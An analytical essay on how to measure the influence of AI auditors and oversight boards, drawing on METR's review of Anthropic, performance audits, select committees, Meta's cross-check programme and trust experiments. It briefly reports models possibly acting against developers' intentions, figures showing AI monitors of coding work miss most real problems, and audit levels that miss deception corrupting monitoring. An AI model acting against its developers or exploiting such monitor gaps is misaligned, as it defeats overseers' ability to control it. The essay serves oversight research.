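Anthropic added a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. The test makes Anthropic less dependent on its employees' beliefs about a model. Anthropic also asked how much AI was speeding up its research, as well as whether AI could replace its researchers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged its research to be significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also looked at other fields, including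 robotics, biotechnology and energy, whereas in February it had treated AI research as an early proxy for all of them. Some of the new evidence is limited, and the estimate of a 10 per cent speed-up in robotics came from one interview.

Anthropic had been moving in this direction before METR began its review, so METR can't simply be credited with all three changes. In February, Anthropic had said that it hoped to develop new methods of assessment as the old ones stopped being informative. It was already tracking the pace of improvement in its models, and its recommendations for the industry covered AI that could "dramatically accelerate" research without fully automating it. Timing can also mislead. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, dates a new version to 2 April, eight days after METR sent its list,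 but a draft could easily have existed for weeks by then.

METR's narrower recommendations are more useful for detecting influence. METR recommended an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", neutral wording, and a clear account of how long each participant had used the model. A company might build a harder test for its own reasons, but it is unlikely to add that particular answer option by coincidence. The August report still draws on employees' opinions, and a substantial number of engineers now think that AI could replace junior colleagues within months. The three broader changes don't imply that Anthropic fixed the survey.

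The risk rating for automated research also changed, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic made the same change for the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions, and in a later document it attributed that change to increased uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Crediting METR with every more cautious sentence in the August report would overstate its influence.

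### What audited officials report

State audit offices have faced the question of influence for much longer. Many carry out performance audits, which examine whether a public programme works well and uses money sensibly, rather than whether its accounts are correct. Researchers usually study the effects of these audits by asking officials who have been through one.

For a long time there was little evidence about the effects of audits. Van Loocke and Put found only fourteen empirical studies for their 2011 review, and these were hard to compare because their questions and definitions differed so much. According to a summary by Troupin and Put (2010), the audits had in several cases led to recommendations being implemented. *Impact van performantie-audit. Lessen uit recent onderzoek (2008-2016)* (Put, 2017), a later review of about thirty studies, found a moderately positive effect. The effect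 depended partly on the quality of the audit report, the relationship between auditor and auditee, whether anyone followed up the recommendations, and whether parliament took an interest. However, Jeppesen and colleagues, who study the Nordic countries, write that the use of state audit rests on assertions of a positive impact, without much empirical evidence.

An audit's apparent influence depends on whether researchers ask if it was useful or if it led to changes. Raudla, Taro, Agu and Douglas (2016) surveyed Estonian officials who had experienced at least one performance audit by the National Audit Office between 2005 and 2012. The officials regarded the audits as useful even though these did not often lead to specific changes in policy or practice, according to Taro's doctoral thesis, *The Attribution Problem in Performance Measurement in the Public Sector* (2016).

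Some of an audit's influence may be on how staff think. Researchers distinguish *instrumental* use, in which an organisation acts on an audit, from *conceptual* use, in which its staff come to understand a problem differently, and *strategic* use, as when a manager cites an audit to defend a budget. It would be conceptual use if an auditor led an AI company's researchers to stop treating their colleagues' opinions as strong evidence about a model, and better tests may follow a year later. Because staff can easily claim that their thinking has changed, an evaluator can look for the change in the reasons they give for later decisions, especially in documents they did not write for the auditor.

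*Impact of performance audit on the Administration* (Desmedt and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of Belgian federal bodies that measured all three uses with ten variables. The survey covered audits from 2005 to 2010 and went to 148 people, of whom 47 (32 per cent) gave usable answers. With so few answers, the results could be far from the true figures. Suppose 28 of the 47, or 60 per cent, had reported a change. If none of the other 101 people had seen one, the true share would be 19 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 87 per cent. The management of the audited organisations also identified the people to survey, which could favour those with a good opinion of the audit or of their employer.

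Using surveys in Scandinavia, Johnsen and Reichborn-Kjennerud analysed separately whether civil servants found audits useful and whether audits helped to hold ministers to account, caused changes, and brought improvements. An audit can easily cause a change that isn't an improvement. For example, an office can introduce a new form that makes its work slower and no better.

Pattyn and Chan of Leiden University carried out a newer survey on performance audits at all Dutch ministries from 2018 to 2021. They used a questionnaire already tried in Canada and Belgium, which should make the countries easier to compare. *Boost the Impact of Your Performance Audits*, which describes the Dutch survey, still calls the evidence ambiguous, partly because audits vary so much.

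All these surveys record what officials believe. Taro warns that people readily see causes where there are none, and that an audit office's routine feedback forms cannot separate the effect of an audit from that of the government's own plans or lobbying. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking each respondent to name one change, say when planning for it began and produce the document that records it. The same request would work in an AI company, where engineers may also misremember who first suggested a new test.

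### Are new procedures only paperwork?

Even a documented change may exist mainly to satisfy the auditor. Michael Power made this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread rapidly through British public life. Auditors rarely have time to examine an organisation's work directly, so they examine its systems for controlling the work. The organisation then builds systems that are easy to examine, with written policies, forms and a dedicated department. The auditor confirms that the systems exist and the public feels reassured, although nobody has checked whether the work is any good. Power called this separation between audit and real work "decoupling". He also described the opposite danger, "colonisation", in which the audit affects the work but distorts it, because staff focus on whatever the auditor will look at.

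AI auditing is exposed to both. Under the Illinois law, for instance, an auditor checks whether a developer complies with a safety framework that the developer wrote, much like the arrangement Power described. The two objections that METR dropped also fit his argument, since Anthropic could satisfy them by rewording its report without changing the survey. But METR kept its other seven objections and said openly that the evidence was inadequate, which an auditor only performing a ritual would have had little reason to do.

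The Estonian results also fit poorly with Power's argument. Officials reported few specific changes but still found the audits useful. If performance audits mostly generated paperwork, they should have reported many new procedures and little benefit. This doesn't refute Power, because feeling that an audit was useful may be part of the comfort he had in mind. An evaluator needs figures on how a new control performs, because opinions can't settle whether it works.

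Anthropic's August report contains some figures on how the company uses AI models to monitor its staff's AI models. By thezvi's account, one monitor covers a quarter of the coding work in which a model might take a consequential action, and researchers read about 50 suspicious cases a week. A filter between the monitor and the researchers cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two measures it also discards most of the real problems. These figures let a reader judge the monitoring and ask for a better filter, which an announcement that monitoring had begun would not have done.

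It also helps to see what a company does when its own procedure gives an unwelcome result. In February, Opus 4.6 exceeded the 0.6 threshold that Anthropic had set for ruling out danger, and Anthropic turned to a staff survey. The company can fairly reply that it needed other evidence because the test was no longer conclusive above that threshold, but the survey was more subjective than the test.

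Anthropic's change to a threshold for dangerous biology is harder to defend. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but it also means that a company can make a safety procedure less strict and still produce all the records of a procedural change.

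Some paperwork is worth having even if it doesn't make a model safer by itself. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work. Without such logs, an auditor who arrives after an accident may be unable to find out what happened.

### Signs that are hard to fake

A sign of influence is hard to fake when faking it would take a company about as much money or effort as making the real change. Passing a retest on cases the company has not seen meets this standard, because fixing the fault is usually the easiest way to pass. The continued absence of a fault over several audits also meets it, provided that each auditor looks equally hard. A long delay to a valuable product is expensive too, but the expense proves only that the company had a serious reason, which may have been a bug.

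New policies, training sessions and job titles are weaker signs of influence because they take much less effort. A head of safety who has never stopped or changed a project may have no power to do so, so an evaluator should ask for an example of a decision that went against the product team's wishes. Repair times taken from the company's own records are also weak evidence, because staff can easily mark a fault as fixed when it isn't. Outsiders can rarely see the records behind such claims, but an embedded evaluator with access to the company's internal systems could check them.

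Some easy changes are informative because they could embarrass the company. Adding a "less than 1 per cent" option to a staff survey takes a minute, but if half the staff then decline to choose it, the company can no longer cite the survey as evidence that the risk is very low. A company that wanted only to appear to reform would prefer to ask 200 people the old question, which would address METR's complaint about the sample but leave the result as uninformative as before.

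## How can influence on what is discussed and decided be measured?

Before a company redesigns a survey or delays a release, someone with authority has to decide that the problem deserves attention. Political scientists call influence at this stage agenda-setting. It affects which issues people discuss and decide, rather than what they decide. If an auditor's report leads a company's directors to discuss a risk they had never considered, the auditor has influenced them even if they take no action.

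The evidence of agenda-setting is in minutes, hearings, official reports and news stories, most of which people wrote for other purposes.

### Who takes up the issue

The company's leadership is usually the most important audience, because it controls money and staff. Signs of influence on leadership include a new regular item at directors' meetings, a budget for work on the problem, and a request for the auditor's or board's advice before a decision. Other companies may act on a report about a competitor, for example by running a test that an auditor designed for that competitor.

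Lawmakers and regulators leave the best public records because they publish dated hearings, drafts and bills. Journalists and researchers can't change a product themselves, but they often bring an issue to the attention of people who can.

An evaluator should record influence on each of these four audiences separately, because success with one is little evidence of success with the others. A company may, for example, act on a private warning that never reaches a newspaper. General claims of influence don't make these distinctions, as when Turner writes on Meta's behalf that regulators, platforms and policymakers are increasingly looking to the Oversight Board as a model. To check this claim, an evaluator would need to name a regulator and find a dated document in which that regulator copied something from the Board.

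### What British select committees achieve

Political scientists have studied the same problem in the British House of Commons. Its select committees are small cross-party groups of members of Parliament, and most committees monitor one government department. They choose their own subjects, question ministers and other witnesses, and publish reports. The government normally replies within two months but does not have to follow their recommendations. Meta's Oversight Board is in much the same position when it gives policy advice.

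*Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (Benton and Russell, 2013) covers seven committees from 1997 to 2010. Benton and Russell graded recommendations by the size of the change requested, recorded whether the government's reply accepted them, and then looked for evidence of what the government had done. They also interviewed people on both sides, including committee members and government officials.

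The government accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations at least in part, and implemented a similar share. Requests for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those for major changes also succeeded. The government left some promises unfulfilled and later carried out some ideas it had rejected, perhaps because ministers may find it easier to adopt an idea later than to concede it to a committee in public. Judging influence by the official replies alone would therefore overstate the effect of some recommendations and understate that of others.

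Benton and Russell also identified seven forms of influence outside recommendations. Committees contributed to wider debates and gathered evidence that other people used. They drew attention to neglected issues, which could lead a department to change its priorities. They acted as brokers in disputes, for instance by giving two departments a position that both could accept. They made ministers explain their decisions, and they exposed failures. Finally, they created fear, which led officials preparing a policy to think about how they would defend it to a committee and to take more care.

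This fear is an anticipatory effect, and it leaves the fewest records. Evidence for it comes mostly from interviews, in which officials may exaggerate how carefully they work. In an AI company, an evaluator could look for it in comments on drafts. If an engineer wrote "METR will ask about this" beside a weak argument and a colleague then ran another test, the expected review probably influenced them.

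The Institute for Government, a British think tank, later examined the Defence and Home Affairs committees and a parliamentary commission on banking standards. It drew on more than forty interviews, identified six sources of influence and advised committees to spend more time on the "softer" ones.

A committee's influence also depends on the subject it chooses. Between 2010 and 2015, the Justice Committee influenced penal policy mostly through specialised inquiries or ones it started on its own initiative. It had less effect when it examined the government's flagship policies, to which ministers were already committed. Similarly, an AI company may be more open to advice about a risk it has not yet considered than about the release of its main model.

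### How to trace an issue

To assess whether an oversight board put a problem on a company's agenda, such as chatbots' tendency to flatter their users, an evaluator can start by finding when the company first mentioned it. The evaluator lists the words people have used for the problem, then searches for them in company documents going back well before the board's report. The next step is to look for other possible causes in the weeks before that first mention, such as a lawsuit or a competitor's announcement.

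Checking when a subject was first discussed is better for ruling out influence than for proving it. If the product team was discussing flattery a year before the report, the board did not introduce the subject, although it may have brought it to the directors' attention. If the first mention came a week after the report, the board may have prompted it, but so may a newspaper article from the same week. Name changes can also mislead researchers. In April 2024 Meta renamed part of its cross-check programme from "Early Response Secondary Review" to "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review". Someone who searched only for the old name would find that it disappeared from Meta's documents, even though the programme continued.

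Coding minutes or hearings shows how much attention an issue gets. Researchers write rules for assigning each item to a subject, and at least two people apply the rules independently. They then have to check that the coders agree more often than they would by chance, usually with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 agenda items, each marks 10 as being about flattery, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Of the 15 items that at least one coder marked, both marked only five. They would agree on about 82 of the 100 by chance, because most items are obviously about something else. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

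Reliable coding can show that flattery rose from 2 to 9 per cent of the directors' agenda after the report, and whether similar subjects rose as well, but not that the directors used the time well. The company also writes its own minutes, often with lawyers in mind, so an hour of argument may appear as "the committee noted the report".

Citations and reused wording can connect a document to the board more directly. The evaluator should distinguish a passing mention from use as evidence, and both from use in a decision. A distinctive phrase is better evidence of copying than a common one, and a repeated mistake is better still, because two writers are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. Where a phrase appears also matters. On its page about cross-check, Meta reprints each of the Board's recommendations before answering it, so a search would find the Board's words there even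 if Meta had refused every one. A missing citation is only weak evidence that the board had no influence, since a company may not want to credit a critic.

Interviews can explain why people acted, provided the evaluator questions each side separately. The interviewer should start by asking what led to the decision, without mentioning the auditor or board, and only later ask about its role. Auditors have a reason to claim credit. Company staff may deny the auditors' influence to seem in control, or exaggerate it to seem responsive. The most convincing testimony is awkward for the speaker, such as an engineer's admission that the team had missed the problem. As with surveys of audited officials, each account needs a supporting document.

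### How cross-check reached Meta's agenda

Meta's cross-check programme gives some posts extra review before the company enforces its rules. When an ordinary user's post appears to break a rule, Meta usually removes it at once. A post by someone on a cross-check list stays up until further reviewers have looked at it, which took more than five days on average when the Oversight Board examined the programme.

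The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* gives a dated history of the Board's work on cross-check. The Board first heard of the programme while reviewing the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Meta had not mentioned it in its materials and described it only when the Board asked whether the accounts had received different treatment. In May 2021 the Board recommended that Meta explain cross-check publicly and report how often it led to mistakes.

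In September the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The Board publicly asked Meta to be open on 21 September, and Meta briefed it the next day. The Board concluded that the company had "not been fully forthcoming". Facebook's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) records that Meta, then still called Facebook, asked the Board for a full review on 28 September.

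Meta did not ask for a review in the four months after the Board's recommendations, but it did so within weeks of the Wall Street Journal's articles. The articles therefore probably influenced the timing more than the Board did. The leaked documents show that some Meta employees already considered the special treatment "not publicly defensible", so neither the Board nor the newspaper introduced the subject inside the company. The Board's existence still made a difference, since without it Meta might have dealt with the scandal privately.

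The Board had more influence over what Meta then discussed. Meta had asked it three questions: how to balance fairness with flexibility, how to govern the lists and whom to put on them. The Board sent Meta 74 questions of its own, and Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all. The Board's opinion, published in December 2022, covered several subjects that Meta had not raised.

| Subject | In Meta's questions? | What the Board recommended | Meta's response |
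|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on the lists | Yes | Publish clear criteria that separate human rights from business reasons | Agreed in part, with no plan to publish the detailed criteria |
| Severe posts awaiting review | No | Consider removing or hiding them in the meantime | Agreed, and said it already removed the worst |
| Backlog of reviews | No | Clear it without selecting fewer posts | Agreed |
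| Appeals to the Board | No | Guarantee them for every post the Board may review | Agreed |
| Labels on protected accounts | Only as "transparency" | Mark politicians, businesses and others publicly | Declined |
| Views of harmful posts left up | Only as "transparency" | Publish figures and goals for reducing them | Declined |

The comparison is good evidence that the Board changed the public discussion, because Meta had to take a position on severe posts, delays and appeals. It does not prove that Meta's staff had never considered these issues. Meta had already made significant changes to cross-check in the year before the opinion, and the Board understood these changes to be at least partly a response to public criticism.

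Meta agreed to 11 of the 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* reported the combined total of 26, and its headline included both the agreement and Meta's refusal to disclose who was on the lists.

Meta did change some practices. It cut a list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in half* puts the reduction at 55 per cent and adds that Meta had cleared the backlog. The time taken to resolve a case fell by 96 per cent for nine in ten of the review jobs created in the first half of 2023.

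The list contained what Meta calls "technical corrections", which block enforcement in narrow situations, for example when a reputable publisher posts so often that the spam filter flags it. The Hill's headline suggests a much broader exemption, so an evaluator who relied on press coverage could credit the Board with too large a change. Faster review isn't always better either, because Meta had said it might let an earlier decision stand when posts arrived faster than staff could review them. That would shorten the queue without anyone examining the posts again.

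Turner (2025) writes in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that in March 2025 the teams behind Meta's cross-check program consulted the Board before deciding how to extend the program to more users. One result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which has posts reviewed several times before a final decision. A request for advice at that stage is a stronger sign of influence than a polite reply to a published opinion. But Meta already had Dynamic Multi Review in 2023, so the Board may only have affected how much Meta spent on it. Meta also has an interest in showing that the Board it pays for is useful. The options the teams brought to the Board would show whether it changed their minds.

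### The spread of METR's time horizon

METR's time-horizon measure became influential without being a recommendation. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they then fitted a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

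Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

To work out when METR's time-horizon measure began to have influence, an evaluator has to separate it from the older idea behind it. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo had already proposed describing AI systems by how long people need to do the tasks the systems can do. A search for general talk about "longer tasks" would therefore give METR too much credit. METR contributed a method that produced comparable numbers, and an evaluator can trace its influence by searching for the more distinctive phrase "50 per cent time horizon".

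In August 2025, OpenAI included the measure in its safety document for GPT-5, citing METR's estimate of slightly more than two hours. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support, used METR's results to describe how quickly AI was improving.

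These uses differ in how strongly they show influence. OpenAI's document shows that the company thought the number worth publishing, but it might have released GPT-5 regardless. The international report used METR's results as evidence, which goes further than a passing mention. The British institute used the same method to measure progress on a different kind of task, so the approach had become part of a government's own testing. An interview could establish to what extent its staff took the approach from METR.

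Lawmakers have been slower to take up time horizons. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 both identify the largest AI developers by revenue and computing power, and neither uses time horizons. A good reason for that choice could be that a company can count computing operations while it trains a model, whereas a time horizon depends on which tasks the evaluator selects and is available only after testing.

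A measure can also become widely known but misunderstood. A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of two-hour jobs, so people can't rely on it for them. Nor does the horizon measure how long the model can work alone. METR also calculates the horizon for 80 per cent success, which is several times shorter. An evaluator should therefore record whether each document that cites the measure gives the success rate and the type of task. Articles that leave these out may be evidence that METR is well known, but not that readers understand AI any better.

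### When attention changes nothing

Critics of agenda-setting measures can reasonably object that an issue can get attention without anything improving. Part of the cross-check case supports them. In May 2021 the Board asked Meta to report how often cross-check decisions were wrong compared with ordinary ones. At the end of 2022 Meta still had not shown the Board that it tracked the difference. In its response to the opinion, Meta promised to work towards an annual report but said "we cannot commit to which exact metrics will be public".

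By then the issue had been the subject of a newspaper investigation, 74 questions and a long published opinion. It would have scored highly on any measure of attention, but the public still could not tell whether cross-check achieved its stated purpose of making Meta's decisions more accurate.

An evaluator can avoid mistaking discussion or a decision for success by recording four dates for each issue: when the company first discussed it, when it made a decision, when its practice changed, and when someone measured the result. For Meta's error rates, only the first two dates could be filled in by March 2023. Filling in the last date requires repeating the original measurement, as researchers did when they audited commercial face-analysis systems a second time.

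Judging a board by the attention it attracts may also encourage it to chase headlines. A dispute over a celebrity's post will get more coverage than the wrongful removal of Indigenous art, even if wrongful removals of that kind are more common. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the start date of each inquiry with earlier press coverage. If most inquiries begin just after a burst of news, journalists are setting the board's agenda. The record on cross-check is mixed, because the Board made its first recommendations before the leak but began its full review afterwards.

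It can still make sense for a board to follow the news. The Board got much further with Meta in September 2021 than it had in May, probably because the scandal made Meta more willing to act. But other subjects may lose attention, since a company has limited time and staff. When the Board recommended that more than one employee approve each addition to the cross-check lists, Meta objected that this would take people away from urgent cases. Researchers who code a company's minutes should therefore also record which subjects were discussed less when the board's issue took up more time.

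## Is public confidence a sign that oversight works?

An auditor that aims to inform the public can succeed even if nothing changes inside the company. Asking people whether they feel more confident is an obvious but ambiguous measure of that success, because confidence can rise when an auditor finds good evidence of safety or when readers see the word "independent" and read no further.

### Confidence in whom?

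People can have confidence in the auditor, in the company it examined or in AI generally, and an audit can affect each differently. Suppose an auditor reports that a company's chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in a mental health crisis. Readers may trust the auditor more and the company less, without changing their view of AI generally. The auditor has served them well, even though a poll about the company would show that confidence fell.

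Greater public trust in the company, the auditor or AI in general may be a bad sign if the audit was weak. Suppose an auditor spends four days on a model, overlooks a serious fault and reports no problems. Readers who now trust the company more are worse informed than before. If they trust the auditor more, they will also believe its next weak report. If they conclude that AI in general is safer, they are judging many companies from one weak audit.

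Warranted confidence is trust that rises and falls with the quality of the evidence for it. In a dissertation on trust in AI, Scharowski sets a similar goal of matching both trust and distrust to a system's trustworthiness. Outsiders usually can't observe trustworthiness, so the quality of the evidence is the more practical standard. By that standard, trust based on an uninformative audit is unwarranted even if the system happens to be safe.

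### How far a clean report should move belief

Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much confidence a report deserves. Suppose that 30 of every 100 AI systems have a serious fault, and that an auditor finds 60 per cent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. The auditor will find 18 faulty systems and miss 12. It will give a clean report to 82 systems, including the 12 it missed, so the chance of a serious fault after a clean report is about 15 per cent. An auditor that finds 90 per cent of the faults would miss only three and clear 73 systems, and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

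If *p* is the chance of a fault before the audit and *d* is the detection rate, meaning the share of existing faults that the auditor finds, then:

chance of a fault after a clean report = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Chance of a fault before the audit | Auditor finds 30% | Auditor finds 60% | Auditor finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 51% | 38% | 13% |

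How likely a reader thought a fault was before the audit matters as much as the quality of the audit. If neither audit finds a fault, a system that started with a 60 per cent chance of one and had an excellent audit is about as risky as a system that started at 30 per cent and had a mediocre audit. Two people with different initial estimates can therefore read the same clean report, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to use the product.

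The same arithmetic shows why audits should not make people more confident in every company. In the first example, readers should put the chance of a fault at 15 per cent for each of the 82 cleared systems and 100 per cent for each of the 18 in which the auditor found one, so the average is still 30 per cent. Until someone repairs a fault, the auditor has only sorted the safer systems from the more dangerous ones. If confidence in all the audited companies rises before any repairs, either people were too pessimistic at the start or they are reading too much into the reports.

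The detection rate also depends on whether the company showed the auditor everything. Suppose an auditor finds 90 per cent of the faults in whatever it examines, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the company withheld the faulty part. The auditor's overall detection rate is then 45 per cent, and a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only from 30 per cent to 19 per cent.

### What the AI Assurance Levels tell a reader

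Researchers can estimate an auditor's detection rate by planting known faults, but readers seldom know that rate. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 give readers a rougher guide by describing what an auditor could have noticed with a given amount of time and access.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
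|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records and interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
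| 3: high | Years; full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Sample conclusions from Brundage and colleagues show how much the claims differ. A level 1 auditor might write that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor might write that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Only the second auditor has checked what the company did as well as what the model did. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, less time than even a typical level 1 audit takes.

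An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about the system it tested. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, the public version of a model may be well protected while staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions, or the company may relax a filter soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A level 1 report that is six months old may no longer describe the current product.

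The assurance level does not show whether the result was good, since an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. It also does not provide the detection rate for the formula. A skilled team with level 1 access might find more than a careless team with level 2 access, and nobody has measured how many faults auditors find at each level. Readers may also mistake "level 1" for the top grade, while "limited assurance" is harder to misread.

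Higher audit levels also cost more. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above that. If the public trusted level 1 and level 2 audits equally, a company that only wanted to reassure the public would have little reason to pay for level 2.

### Do certificates make people trust AI?

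Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results. Most use a certificate or label, which is much simpler than an audit report, and most use imaginary AI systems.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. Participants imagined applying for a job through "MyJob", an AI system that decides who gets an interview, and some of them saw a certification label for trustworthy AI. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a plain label raised it by 2.06 points and a label listing seven principles raised it by 2.63. Both samples were recruited through social media and personal messages, and most participants were young and lived in Germany. In the third experiment, with 846 people chosen to represent the British population,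 the effect was smaller but still substantial, at about 0.8 points, and it was about as large for a music recommender as for the job system.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no statistically significant effect of certification or formal verification on people's trust in an AI adviser or the amount they would invest through it. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's AI adviser invest it. One group learned nothing about checks on the adviser. Another learned that TÜV, a German organisation known for inspecting cars, had certified it. A third learned that it had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified for every possible input. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.16 without any assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and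 3.04 with the proof. The average investment was about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 respectively.

Participants' average rating of how well they understood the adviser did rise, from 2.95 with no assurance to 3.30 with the proof, although only experts can follow such a proof. Feeling better informed is a poor sign of warranted confidence if people can't say what they have learned.

The wording shown to participants may explain part of the conflict. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the TÜV certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. In the British experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that experts had checked the labelled system against criteria for trustworthy AI, and pointed out when a system had no label. The two studies also differ in product, country and issuer, so this is only a guess. But if a frank caveat removes most of the effect, judging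 auditors by how much trust they create would reward them for leaving the caveat out.

Trust in the issuer also seems to matter. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A seal can also backfire. *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment on website seals with 757 participants, found that scepticism about a seal made people mistrust the provider more and feel less protected. An auditor therefore needs some credibility of its own before its verdict can inform anyone, and a poll about the company alone would not show whether the auditor has it.

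A certificate affects people's trust less once they have used the product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Before they used it, average trust was 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones, and people were slightly less vigilant with a certified system. Afterwards, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate. But certification helped users of unreliable systems to follow correct advice more often. This is a benefit, though a full test would also count how often they rejected wrong advice.

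### Do people trust a board's decisions?

The closest experiment to a test of an oversight board is about content moderation. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), US Facebook users saw a series of moderation decisions attributed to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. They considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision affected their judgment of legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it.

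A board can lose public approval by ruling correctly. If Meta's Oversight Board restores an offensive post that Meta's rules allow, many people will think less of the Board, however carefully it reasoned. To separate views of the Board's procedure from reactions to its ruling, an evaluator could ask people about the procedure before telling them the result, or ask only people who disliked the result whether they still accept the Board's right to decide.

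An oversight board can also have practical influence while its legitimacy is in doubt. Douek (2024) credits Meta's Oversight Board with meaningful independence from the company, with revealing how Meta works and with real reforms, yet titles the paper *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*. A poll could detect any doubts about the Board's authority that a list of reforms would miss, but it would not show the reforms themselves.

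### What polls measure

Most Americans support independent testing of AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 adults, 89 per cent supported requiring an independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, including 53 per cent who strongly supported it. Gallup found that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republican voters preferred mandatory to voluntary testing by 71 to 17 per cent, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

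These results show that people want audits, but they don't measure satisfaction with them, since someone can support independent review without having heard of any AI auditor. Part of the demand probably comes from distrust of the companies, since 43 per cent of Verasight's respondents thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

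Trust in AI itself is low even though many people use it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans' use of AI was rising while their opinion of it worsened. Only 21 per cent trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, although 51 per cent used AI for research, as AI Directory (2026) reports. Measuring use is therefore a poor substitute for asking people about trust. They may use a tool they distrust because it is quick or their employer expects it.

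Polls like these can't reveal much about a particular auditor, because many other things affect the answers. In Gallup's polling on AI, the share of adults under 30 who expressed at least some trust fell from 30 per cent in 2025 to 20 per cent in 2026. Over the same year, the share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73 to 79 per cent. An excellent audit published that spring would have coincided with the decline in trust, but it would be unfair to blame the audit for it.

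### The expectation gap

Financial auditors have long known that the public expects more from an audit than auditors promise, a difference accountants call the expectation gap. An auditor who signs a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, but many people take the signature to mean that the business is sound and free of fraud. When the company collapses, they question the auditor's work.

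Consumers also read too much into certification when accountants began to certify online shops. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal that covered a shop's business practices and security. Consumers who saw the seal expected better products, even though it did not cover product quality.

People could easily make a similar mistake about AI audits. If a developer announces that the audit Illinois requires found it fully compliant with its own safety framework, many readers will probably conclude that its models are safe, even though the auditor did not say so and may have thought the framework far too lenient.

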